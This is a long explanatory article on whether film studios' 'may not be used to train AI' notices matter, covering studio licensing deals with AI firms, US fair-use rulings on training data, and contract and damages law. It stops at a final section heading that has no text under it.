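One attorney conceded that if a case goes to trial, it may help the studio to have told people explicitly that they did not have permission, according to The A.V. Club. The publication added that judges and juries tend to be harsher on those who ignore a warning than on those who can plausibly plead ignorance. A letter can give Universal this benefit more reliably, because a developer can say that nobody on its staff sat through the credits of *The Odyssey*. Midjourney has admitted receiving Disney's letter, so it cannot plead ignorance of it.

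## The case for selling permission instead of refusing it

Even if the notice adds little in court, it could help Universal in a negotiation. An AI company has no reason to pay for something the owner seems willing to give away, so a studio that wants a fee must first refuse. On this view, the ban in the credits of *The Odyssey* is an opening position, and studios should license their films for training once somebody offers enough. A developer that expects to win on fair use might still pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get clean, high-resolution files from the studio.

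Disney did much the same on 11 December 2025, when it announced a licence for OpenAI to use its characters and sent Google a cease-and-desist letter (Storyboard18, 2025). The letter accused Google of training AI models on Disney's property without permission. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told CNBC that "the ball is in their court", according to Fortune (2025). *‘Creativity is the new productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him defending the OpenAI deal by saying "we'd rather participate" in AI's growth.

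By September 2026, Google was willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars for permission to train on the big studios' libraries, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by Pulliam-Moore (2026) in *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI*. In 2024, Google and Meta had reportedly offered "tens of millions", but Disney and Netflix were unwilling to license their content at that time, according to Engadget's *Meta and Google want to make AI deals with Hollywood studios*. The reports rest on unnamed sources and may concern different sets of films, but they suggest that refusing to license has not driven the buyers away and may have raised the price.

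### What film companies have agreed to so far

The main deals differ most in whether the developer may train on a studio's work or only let customers make pictures of its characters.

| Companies | What the developer may use | Money disclosed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionsgate and Runway (September 2024) | Lionsgate's catalogue, to train a custom model for the studio | None | Expanded in June 2026, with little to show from the custom model |
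| Disney and OpenAI (December 2025) | More than 200 characters, in pictures and videos that users request | A planned $1 billion investment by Disney in OpenAI | Abandoned |
| A24 and Google DeepMind (summer 2026) | None of A24's existing films | A reported $75 million investment by Google in A24 | Under way |
| Disney and Adobe (November 2026) | Disney's characters, settings and art styles, to train private models | None | Just beginning |

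Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, is the clearest example of a film company supplying its catalogue for training. Runway (2024), a startup that makes video-generation tools, announced that it would build a new model "customized on Lionsgate's proprietary catalog". Only Lionsgate would be able to use that model, according to TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?*, so access to its films was at least part of what the studio gave Runway in return for the tool. Runway also said it was considering ways to offer such models as templates to individual creators.

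A year later the results were disappointing. A person familiar with the project told TheWrap that Lionsgate's catalogue of more than 20,000 titles was "too small to create a model", and that Disney's would be too. Lionsgate replied that its AI work was continuing "as planned" and that its deal with Runway was not exclusive.

When Runway and Lionsgate expanded their partnership, Runway (2026) said the original deal was for using its tools to plan scenes, storyboard and produce finished shots. Runway did not mention the custom model in the announcement. Lionsgate took a stake in Runway, and the two plan a short episodic series based partly on stories the studio already owns. According to IIPLA, Lionsgate did not pay cash for the stake, so it is unclear what it gave in return. Pulliam-Moore wrote in September that nothing concrete had yet come out of the partnership.

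Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI under their deal, according to Disney's release, though headlines can give the impression that OpenAI was paying that sum for Disney's characters. OpenAI was to pay for the characters at an undisclosed rate, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The three-year licence was to cover animated, masked and creature characters, but no actor's likeness or voice.

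Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI could also train on Disney's films. 92.9 The Wave's *Disney Signs $1 Billion OpenAI Deal, Licenses 200+ Characters To Sora Platform* (2025) reported that the agreement prohibited it. The DeepLearning.AI article said the agreement let OpenAI "train" Sora to depict the characters, which may loosely mean that Sora could generate them. Disney's release does not mention training. Sora's users had already been making unapproved Disney characters, so OpenAI had little need for new footage to teach it what they looked like.

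The question became moot when OpenAI closed Sora about four months later. The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* quotes Iger telling Deadline that "the deal is not moving forward". When Disney announced the deal, the companies still had to negotiate definitive agreements and get board approval.

A24, whose *Heretic* was advertised as made without generative AI, agreed to help Google DeepMind develop film-making tools. Google presents the partnership as research into new workflows and techniques. DeepMind gets feedback from working directors but no access to A24's film and television library, according to The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24*. Interaksyon's *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24* reported that a person familiar with the agreement told Reuters it was not a data-training deal. A24's head of communications said the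 company would "rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines". That is close to Iger's reasoning, but A24 made its deal without selling its films as training data.

In Disney's newest deal, Adobe will train private AI models for Disney on the studio's characters, worlds and art styles, and Disney will have its own team of Adobe engineers, according to *Adobe becomes Disney's AI partner to build models on its characters* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear from the announcement how much of the material will be film footage. Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) had already concluded from an earlier stage of the partnership that Disney will use generative AI when it can control what happens to its property.

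No deal licensing Universal's films for AI training has come to light. Google approached Universal but had not secured an agreement by September, according to Pulliam-Moore. The closest known agreement is an August 2026 pact between ByteDance and Universal's trade body, the Motion Picture Association. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance and Hollywood reach copyright pact for AI video and image tools*, describes it as strengthening copyright safeguards on ByteDance's image and video models, which is not the same as permission to train on films. Universal's silence could mean that it firmly refuses to license its films or that it is waiting for a better offer.

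### Models built on licensed material

Some developers advertise that they train only on material they have permission to use. Adobe says this makes its Firefly models "commercially safe", meaning a business can use their output with less fear of a copyright claim. Adobe trained Firefly on licensed and public-domain content, according to gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026). The startup Moonvalley makes a similar claim for its video model, Marey. A customer cannot tell from the word "licensed" whose footage went into a model or what the owners received for it.

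The label also applies to a particular model, not to everything a company sells. Constantin pointed out that Adobe's Firefly service now offers OpenAI's image models alongside Adobe's own. A studio that wants only licensed material therefore has to check which model its artists are using.

Quality is a harder problem. An AI expert told TheWrap in 2025 that a production needs a model with "as much data as possible", because the model has to render muscles, lighting and the physics of a scene correctly. A studio's own films are not enough, and Lionsgate had difficulties even though its custom model was a variant of Runway's general one. The same expert said that Google's Veo 3, which had far more video to learn from, still struggled with lip movements. Video models have improved since then, but this suggests that the amount of data was not the only obstacle.

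Disney's theme-park designers have used Adobe's custom models to turn hand-drawn sketches into concept art. Disney said the models were built on licensed and Disney-owned work. This shows that a company can get useful pictures without taking other people's films, but not that licensed footage alone can produce a convincing shipwreck for a feature film.

The value of permission depends partly on how well models trained only on licensed material work. If they work well, developers will find it harder to claim that they need unlicensed material to build good systems. If they lag behind, developers who pay for footage will be competing against others who took more of it for free, and few would pay much unless they feared losing in court.

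### Who would receive the money

Iger said the OpenAI deal "honors" and "respects" creators, partly because it included a licence fee, according to TheWrap's *Bob Iger Insists $1 Billion OpenAI Deal Is Not a Threat*. But the fee would have gone to Disney, and film-makers who do not own their films receive a share of such income only if a contract entitles them to it.

The form of payment would affect how easily they could claim a share. Luminate's *Sora Pressures Hollywood to Plot AI Licensing Future* describes a possible character licence with an upfront payment and a royalty each time a user's request generates the character. A royalty on pictures of Nolan's Odysseus would show how much that one film had earned. With a single fee for training on Universal's whole library, someone would have to decide how much of the fee belonged to each film.

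Each film's share of a licensing fee could be small. Suppose, for illustration, that Google paid $300 million for a library of 20,000 titles. That would average $15,000 per title, while *The Odyssey* cost $250 million to make. Universal would no doubt value a recent hit more than an old television episode, but even a hundred times the average would be only $1.5 million, and the director would get a fraction of that.

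The Directors Guild has called for fair compensation, but this year's contracts gave the unions only notice of certain licences and a chance to discuss them. The writers' term does not cover systems closed to the public, so it would probably not apply to Lionsgate's custom model or Disney's Adobe models, which are for the studios' own use. If the directors' term has the same limit, studios would not have to notify the Guild of the kind of training deal they have announced.

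Actors have additional leverage because a studio that owns a film may still need their permission to reproduce their faces or voices with AI. "Each production will have a variety of interested rights holders," the attorney Ray Seilie told TheWrap. The actress Chaley Rose told Michigan Public (2025) that she would hate to have her image used without her permission. Disney mostly avoided the need for such permission with OpenAI by choosing cartoon and masked characters. Universal could not do that with *The Odyssey*, a live-action film that shows actors' faces in most scenes. Nolan has no similar claim over the film's style, because copyright does not protect style.

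### When a studio sells and a director refuses

A studio can legally license one developer and sue another without contradicting itself, because copyright lets an owner choose who may copy a film. Selling licenses would also give studios evidence of a market that unlicensed training could harm, which bears on fair use. But it would make it harder to present the notice as an objection to training itself, because the wording, "This work may not be used to train AI", makes no exception for paying customers. If Universal sold permission, its complaint against other developers would be that they had not paid, and a court might then be more willing to award it money than to order a developer to stop.

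Pulliam-Moore thinks taking Google's money could also alienate the studios' workers and audiences. He cites the anger of fans who found AI-generated images in the official art book for *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*. The film still made $2 billion, though fans found the images after it had reached cinemas. The episode shows that some fans care about AI, but it is weak evidence that a training licence would reduce a studio's ticket sales.

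Directors may object to a licence at any price. Nolan has not said publicly whether he would accept one for *The Odyssey*, and as far as anyone has reported, he cannot veto one. A director of his standing could ask for a veto in a contract, but most directors have less bargaining power.

A studio could license its library but leave out the films of directors who refuse. Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license some of its programmes for training but not its entire library, according to The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024). Omitting one film from a library of thousands should cost the studio little, so it has good reason to respect a director's wishes. The cost would grow if many directors refused, especially since developers already find a single studio's catalogue too small.

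A director who agrees and later changes their mind would find the decision hard to reverse. When a licence for characters ends, the developer can block requests for them, but it has no similarly simple way to remove what a model has learned from a film, short of retraining the model without that film. A studio that sells permission to train for three years may in practice be selling it for as long as anyone uses the model, and its price should reflect that.

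## Whether American law lets developers train on films without permission

If training a video model on *The Odyssey* is fair use, a developer in the United States needs no licence and can ignore the notice in the film's credits. As of 5 November 2026, when Williams (2026) reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works without permission. Judges accepted the fair use defence for training in two of the leading cases and rejected it in another. All three cases were about text, so a studio and a developer can each find support in them.

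### The leading cases

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service for researching court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. The startup Ross Intelligence wanted to train a rival search tool on Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then bought about 25,000 legal memos from a contractor whose writers had used thousands of headnotes to frame the memos' questions.

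In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected Ross's fair use defense because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing product.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, heard Ross's appeal on 11 June 2026 and ruled against Ross on 29 September. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it directly. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched.

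This was the first ruling by an American appeals court on AI training, but Ross's system was not generative. It answered questions with passages from existing court decisions. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed this distinction, but copyright lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test how far the reasoning extends. Ross has said it will ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

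*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned generative AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought and scanned millions of printed books. It also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in northern California, held that training on the plaintiffs' books and scanning the books Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He did not accept that Anthropic could keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) makes this distinction in its headline.

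Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to end claims over its pirated library. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, even though Alsup had already held that the training was lawful. A settlement sets no precedent, so a studio could not cite it as a ruling that training on films requires a licence.

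In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over books that Meta had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court as Alsup, ruled two days after him. He found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had almost no evidence of this, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that the result applied only to those thirteen authors, and he thought unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances.

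### How the four factors apply to a film

Judges weigh the four factors together instead of counting how many favour each side. The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three trial court rulings, and which side it would probably favour if a developer trained a video generator on a feature film.

| Factor | Headnotes (*Ross*) | Books (*Bartz*, training only) | Books (*Kadrey*) | A feature film |
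|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Owner | Developer | Developer | Disputed |
| Nature of the work | Developer | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Amount taken | Developer | Developer | Developer | Depends largely on purpose |
| Effect on the market | Owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Disputed |

**Purpose.** Midjourney's claim that training is transformative concerns the purpose of the copying. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, makes the same claim for language models, on the ground that newspapers publish articles to inform or entertain readers, while developers copy them to build models. Chhabria pointed out that people use Llama to edit emails, translate passages and do many other things a novel cannot.

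A video generator has a narrower range of uses, and many customers want its videos for the same reason people watch films. The Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) would help a studio. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The court held that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, even though Warhol had changed how it looked. A studio could make the same argument against a developer that copies a film's sea battles to sell a tool that generates similar scenes.

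The developer would answer that its model learns only general patterns, and that most customers never ask for anything like *The Odyssey*. This is reasonable for a general video model. It would be a weaker answer if the developer had chosen Hollywood films to get output that looked like them, or had advertised the model as a substitute for a studio, as MiniMax did.

Some models analyse video without generating any. A developer who trained one to describe films to blind viewers, for example, would have a better claim to a new purpose than one who trained a video generator. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) concludes from the *Ross* appeal that the court cared about what the model was for. If other courts do the same, American law could allow a company to train one model on a film and forbid it to train another on the same file.

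**Nature.** Copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. Westlaw's headnotes were little more original than copyright requires, which helped Ross on this factor. Nolan's film is highly creative. Anyone can use Homer's story, but not the film's screenplay, photography, performances or music. But this factor rarely decides a case. It went against both Anthropic and Meta, and judges still found their training to be fair use.

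Fair use depends partly on how much of a work is copied. A developer would normally copy the whole film, even if it then cut the film into short clips. That counts against the developer but does not rule out fair use. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against Universal, holding that it was fair use for people to copy entire television programmes with Sony's video recorders to watch later. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search service that showed readers only short extracts.

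Judges tend to accept complete copying when a new purpose requires it and the public does not receive the copy. A video developer could do well on this factor if it had already persuaded the court that its purpose was new. It would do worse if its model could reproduce recognisable scenes. Ross had an advantage here because its users never saw the headnotes.

### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

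The fourth factor covers harm to the market for the work, including markets the owner has not yet entered. The simplest harm is substitution, when people use the copy instead of buying the original. Ross attracted customers who might otherwise have paid for Westlaw. Few people would skip *The Odyssey* because a video generator had trained on it, unless the generator could produce something close to the film.

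Studios therefore need to show another kind of harm, and the most obvious is the fee the developer did not pay. Thomson Reuters claimed this loss as well as lost subscriptions, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Bibas accepted the claim, holding that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument that a missing licence fee counts as harm, because it is circular. An owner could say that anyone who copies a work should have paid for it, even a critic who quotes a novel in a review. If the missing fee always counted as harm, this factor would always favour the owner. A court can count the fee as a loss only if the owner was entitled to it, which is what the fair use analysis is supposed to decide.

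Courts have sometimes avoided this circular reasoning by asking whether a real market for licences exists. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles for their files. Publishers already sold permission for such copying through a clearing house, so the appeals court in New York counted the lost fees as harm to the publishers. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, relies on this case in a brief against OpenAI. The brief cites AI deals by Getty Images, *The New York Times* and the big record companies as evidence that a market for training licences now exists.

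There is less evidence from film. Lionsgate's deal with Runway and Google's reported offers to the big studios support the argument, but the other prominent deals did not clearly include films for training. Universal could still argue that a market is likely to develop, since the law also protects potential markets.

A developer may also be paying for access to material rather than permission to train on it. The Justice Department noted that publishers can sell AI companies special access to paywalled or real-time material whether or not training is fair use. The studios' high-resolution files are the equivalent in film, so Google's offers might reflect the value of good files rather than a belief that it needs permission.

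Mills reports that the Third Circuit has ruled that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That goes well beyond the court's own summary of its decision, which relies on direct competition and a highly similar purpose. The Copyright Alliance would have had good reason to cite such a broad ruling on licensing markets, but its brief cites the decision only on purpose. Its lawyer Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still thinks the reasoning is bad news for developers. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

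### Whether a flood of competing videos counts

Chhabria suggested another kind of harm, called market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce huge numbers of new novels. Even if none copies a particular book, together they could take sales from human authors and give people less reason to write. He thought this argument would often defeat a fair use defense, but the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had barely raised it.

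Alsup disagreed. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright protects authors against copying, not against competition from original work. Chhabria thought the comparison didn't fit, because a company with a language model can produce competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity a person needs.

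The Justice Department took Alsup's side. It called Chhabria's treatment of this factor "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). According to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*, the department's position is that AI output cannot cause harm that counts under this factor unless it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A law review article, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, goes further, arguing that it would be unconstitutional to count non-infringing works as harm merely because they belong to the same genre.

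Proof might be as difficult for a studio as the theory. *The Odyssey* was a hit, and many people presumably went to see it because Nolan had made it. Chhabria himself doubted that AI-generated books would take many sales from famous authors, and thought less well-known writers were in greater danger. The equivalent in film might be cheap children's animation, stock footage or low-budget horror. A studio that mainly releases expensive films by famous directors would not be the best claimant, although it might own many smaller titles that are more vulnerable to AI competition.

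The developer could also repeat Meta's point that a single work matters very little in a large collection, but courts consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The studio would still need data on lost sales. In April 2026 the Third Circuit let the website UpCodes keep publishing technical standards that building codes had incorporated, even though it had copied them word for word. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the result depended on the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market. *Kadrey* ended in much the same way, so a studio that relies on dilution without such data would probably lose.

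### Where the developer got its copy

Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate use that Anthropic had to justify on its own. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training, so the purpose of the training helped excuse them. Ross had not used a pirate site, so its case offers little guidance here. The Copyright Alliance wants courts to count a developer's knowing use of pirated sources heavily against it.

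A company that wants to avoid this problem can buy a printed book and scan it, as Anthropic did. Doing the same with a film is harder because discs and streams are usually encrypted, and American law separately forbids breaking that encryption. There is an exemption for university researchers who analyse films, but it does not cover commercial developers. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, partly for getting around technical protections.

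A studio could therefore lose its claim over training and still win one over how the developer obtained the film. But that win would not let the studio forbid training. If training is otherwise lawful, a developer with a lawfully obtained copy could train on it, and the studio's remedy against a developer with a pirated copy would be for the piracy.

### The government's position

In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It said that training on sound recordings to generate new ones is at best modestly transformative, because the new recordings are aimed at the same audience. This reasoning fits film well. The Office would count lost licence fees against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It also accepted market dilution as a harm, while conceding that this was "uncharted territory".

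The report does not bind any court. The Office issued it as a prepublication version, and Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* still described it that way after the Justice Department's filing of September 2026. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared, and she sued to challenge her removal.

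The White House has since taken the developers' side. In its policy framework of March 2026, it states that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law. It suggests that Congress consider ways for owners to license their works collectively, but that any such law should not decide when a licence is required. Such a law would make it easier for willing developers to pay for licences, but would not require them to.

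The Justice Department argued from this policy when it supported OpenAI. It warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, which would leave them in control of the market. This concern has some merit in film, where a startup could hardly match the sums that Google has reportedly been prepared to spend. The copyright scholar Sag (2026) writes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department "mostly gets it right".

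The court does not have to follow the department, whose argument was about language models trained on written works. Much of that argument depends on the variety of things such models can do. A video developer could make a similar argument but would have to show that its product served a purpose similarly distinct from that of the films used to train it.

In July 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works without consent. It would change the law on training AI with films more directly than anything the White House has proposed, but IAPP's *Fair Use or Free Ride* predicted that it would struggle because Republicans were more interested in deregulation. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have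 to introduce it again.

### What would settle the question for films

The OpenAI litigation in New York will probably produce the next important decision. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls it the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue. But the plaintiffs are newspapers, authors and book publishers, and a ruling that a chatbot has a different purpose from a news article would leave the question of video open to argument. Music is a closer comparison to film, since people listen to songs for entertainment and a music generator makes more songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's Administration Just Sided with OpenAI* considers what the government's position means for the music industry's disputes with Anthropic and Suno, which makes such a generator.

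The Hollywood studios' cases against Midjourney and MiniMax are closer still, but even these might not answer the question. A court could find that the companies infringed copyright by generating characters such as Shrek or Darth Vader on request, and say little about training. The useful ruling for a film like *The Odyssey* would come from a case in which the developer had trained a video generator on whole films but blocked any output that resembled them. The court would then have to decide whether making other videos is a different enough purpose, and whether a lost licence fee or many new competitors count as harm.

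A trial judge's answer would not bind other judges. Both Hollywood cases are in California, where the studios and many AI developers are based, so an appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in that state. Only the Supreme Court or Congress could settle the question nationwide. If the Supreme Court agrees to hear Ross's case, it might rule on whether lost licence fees count, but it could also decide the case simply because Ross was building a rival to Westlaw.

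## What a notice can add to an American lawsuit

As the film's owner, Universal can already sue a developer for copying *The Odyssey*, so in an American court the notice is useful only if it creates a separate claim, defeats one of the developer's defences or increases the damages. The notice is unlikely to create a contract and has little bearing on fair use. It could help Universal prove that an infringement was wilful, and it might support a claim against a developer that deliberately removed the notice.

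### Why the notice is not a contract

In the early 1900s the publisher Bobbs-Merrill printed a warning just below the copyright notice in the novel *The Castaway*. It set the retail price at $1 and stated that a cheaper sale "will be treated as an infringement of the copyright". The department store Macy's knew about the warning but sold the book for 89 cents.

The Supreme Court ruled for Macy's in *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908). Justice William Day wrote that copyright gave the publisher the right to sell its books, but not the right to use a printed notice to control what later buyers charged for them. Macy's had bought 90% of its copies from wholesalers and had not promised anyone to keep to the price in the notice. The publisher relied on copyright law alone and did not claim a contract with the store.

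Universal's notice has the same weakness if the studio wants it to bind everyone who obtains the film. But training differs from reselling a book because it requires new copies. Day said the buyer of a book may sell it again but may not publish a new edition, and that the main purpose of copyright law is to protect the right to multiply copies. A studio that sues over training relies on that right. If the copying is fair use, the studio would need the notice to forbid something that copyright law allows, and *Bobbs-Merrill* suggests that a notice can't do that.

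A contract can restrict people more than copyright does, but only if they had notice of its terms and agreed to them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York held that terms placed below the download button for free software did not bind people who had downloaded it, because they could have done so without seeing the terms or knowing that they were agreeing to anything. The notice in a film's credits appears even later, after the audience has paid for the film and watched it, and nobody has asked them to accept anything.

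Courts sometimes enforce terms that a customer sees only after paying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago upheld a licence that came inside a box of software, but the outside of the box mentioned the licence, the program would not run until the user accepted it, and a buyer who disliked the terms could return the software. The credits of *The Odyssey* offer no such choice. A developer that took the film from a pirate site would have no dealings with Universal, so it would not be party to a contract, even though the piracy would make its copying worse.

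Netflix's ban on training is more likely to be binding, because it is part of a contract with subscribers. If an AI company opened an account and used it to record films, Netflix could sue for breach of contract. Ordinarily, the studio that supplied the film could not bring that claim itself. Nor could Netflix bring it against another developer that bought the recordings without having accepted the terms.

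Federal copyright law can also override a contract, because contracts are a matter of state law and the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright. Courts look for an "extra element" that makes a claim different in kind from an infringement claim. The media company Ziff Davis, whose publications include PCMag, sued OpenAI for unjust enrichment. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025 because it sought to protect essentially the same rights as copyright, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

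Judges disagree about whether a broken promise is enough of an extra element. The judges in *ProCD* thought it was, because a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. The appeals court in New York disagreed in 2022. The lyrics website Genius had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, and the court treated the contract claim as essentially a copyright claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had scraped its users' public posts, partly out of concern that X could use its terms to forbid copying that fair use permits.

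A streaming service's terms are therefore most likely to be enforceable where they cover something other than copying, such as sharing a password or running automated software on the service. This objection applies more strongly to a ban on training, especially if a court has decided that the training is fair use.

### Refusal, bad faith and implied permission

Under *Campbell*, the parody case, a studio cannot defeat fair use merely by showing that it refused permission. The Supreme Court did not hold the rap group's request for a licence against the group, because it might have asked simply to avoid a lawsuit, without believing that it needed permission. If asking counted against fair use, someone who asked out of caution could end up worse off than someone who never asked.

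Universal might argue instead that a developer who read the notice and ignored it acted in bad faith. *Google v. Oracle* (2021) makes that argument difficult. Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform for its Android phones after licensing talks with Java's then owner failed. The Supreme Court found that the copying was fair use. It quoted a judge's remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved" and doubted that bad faith has any role in the fair use analysis.

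Bad conduct may still matter in a stronger case. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held against a magazine its knowing use of a stolen manuscript of President Ford's memoirs to publish a scoop. A developer that trained on a pirated copy of *The Odyssey* would be closer to that magazine than one that bought the film and disregarded a line in the credits. But the evidence against that developer would be the source of its file, and the notice would add little.

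The notice could also affect the argument about lost licence fees. A developer might say that a studio which refuses to license its films cannot complain of losing fees. The appeals court in New York considered a similar point in a 1998 case about a trivia book based on the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The show's owner had shown little interest in publishing such a book, but the court said that copyright law must respect that choice. On this reasoning, the notice would be evidence that Universal had chosen to keep its films out of the training market, though it would be weaker evidence that such a market exists.

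The notice is more useful against a claim that the studio implicitly gave permission, which Midjourney has raised as a possible defence. Courts infer such a licence from what the owner did. In *Effects Associates v. Cohen* (1990), the director Larry Cohen ordered special-effects footage for his horror film *The Stuff* but did not pay the full price for one shot. The Ninth Circuit held that he still had a licence to use it, because the effects company had made the footage at his request and handed it over for the film. An AI company that only obtains a copy of *The Odyssey* has had no comparable dealings with the studio.

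*Field v. Google* (2006) is more useful to developers. A writer sued Google for storing copies of his web pages, although he knew he could prevent this by adding a tag to them. A trial judge in Nevada held that the writer had given Google an implied licence by leaving the tag out. A developer could use the same reasoning against a copyright owner who knew how to object to training and didn't. The argument would be weak for *The Odyssey* itself, because Universal objected in the credits, but somewhat stronger for trailers that Universal put online without an objection.

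### What the notice is worth in damages

A studio that wins an infringement case can claim its losses and the developer's profits from the infringement. It can choose statutory damages instead, which do not require proof of any loss. The court sets them within a range for each work, however many copies the developer made of it. This is how the ranges apply to one film and to a catalogue of 150:

| Finding | One film | 150 films |
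|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement | As little as $200 | As little as $30,000 |
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 | $112,500 to $4.5 million |
| Wilful infringement | Up to $150,000 | Up to $22.5 million |

Proving wilfulness therefore raises the maximum statutory damages by $120,000 for a single film and by $18 million for the catalogue. Even the maximum for one film is a tiny fraction of the budget of *The Odyssey*. If Universal sued over that film alone, a share of the developer's profits or an order to stop using the film could be worth much more. Anthropic's settlement reached $1.5 billion only because it covered so many books.

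To get statutory damages for a published film, the owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Big studios do this routinely, but an independent film-maker might not, and a notice in the credits is no substitute for registration. Anthropic's settlement covered only books that met a registration deadline, which is one reason the company paid for far fewer works than it had downloaded.

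The developer might try to reduce the damages by saying that it did not know it was infringing. The court generally gives this defense no weight if a copy the developer had access to carried an ordinary copyright notice, which consists of the © symbol or the word "Copyright", the year of publication and the owner's name. Studios routinely put this notice in their credits, so a separate sentence about AI does not weaken the defense any further.

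The notice could help Universal prove wilfulness, which requires showing that the developer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. If someone at the company had read the notice, that would prove the company knew Universal objected, but not that it believed the objection was legally correct. A later order in the *Kadrey* case, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), is also relevant. In it, Judge Chhabria relied on a 2012 Ninth Circuit decision for the rule that an infringement is not wilful if the infringer reasonably believed it was making fair use.

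A developer that trained on *The Odyssey* this year could say it believed the training was lawful because of the rulings for Anthropic and Meta. That belief would look less reasonable if courts began to rule against video developers, or if the company's lawyers had warned it that it needed a licence. Piracy is better evidence of wilfulness than ignoring a notice. In a 2026 lawsuit, Elsevier and other publishers allege that Meta infringed wilfully by torrenting millions of books and journal articles from pirate sites, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

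The notice would help the studio least in a lawsuit over a large catalogue. Most films in any set of 150 from Universal's library came out before the studio adopted the notice, so it would have to argue that the notice on a few recent films also warned the developer about all the others.

### Claims over removing the notice

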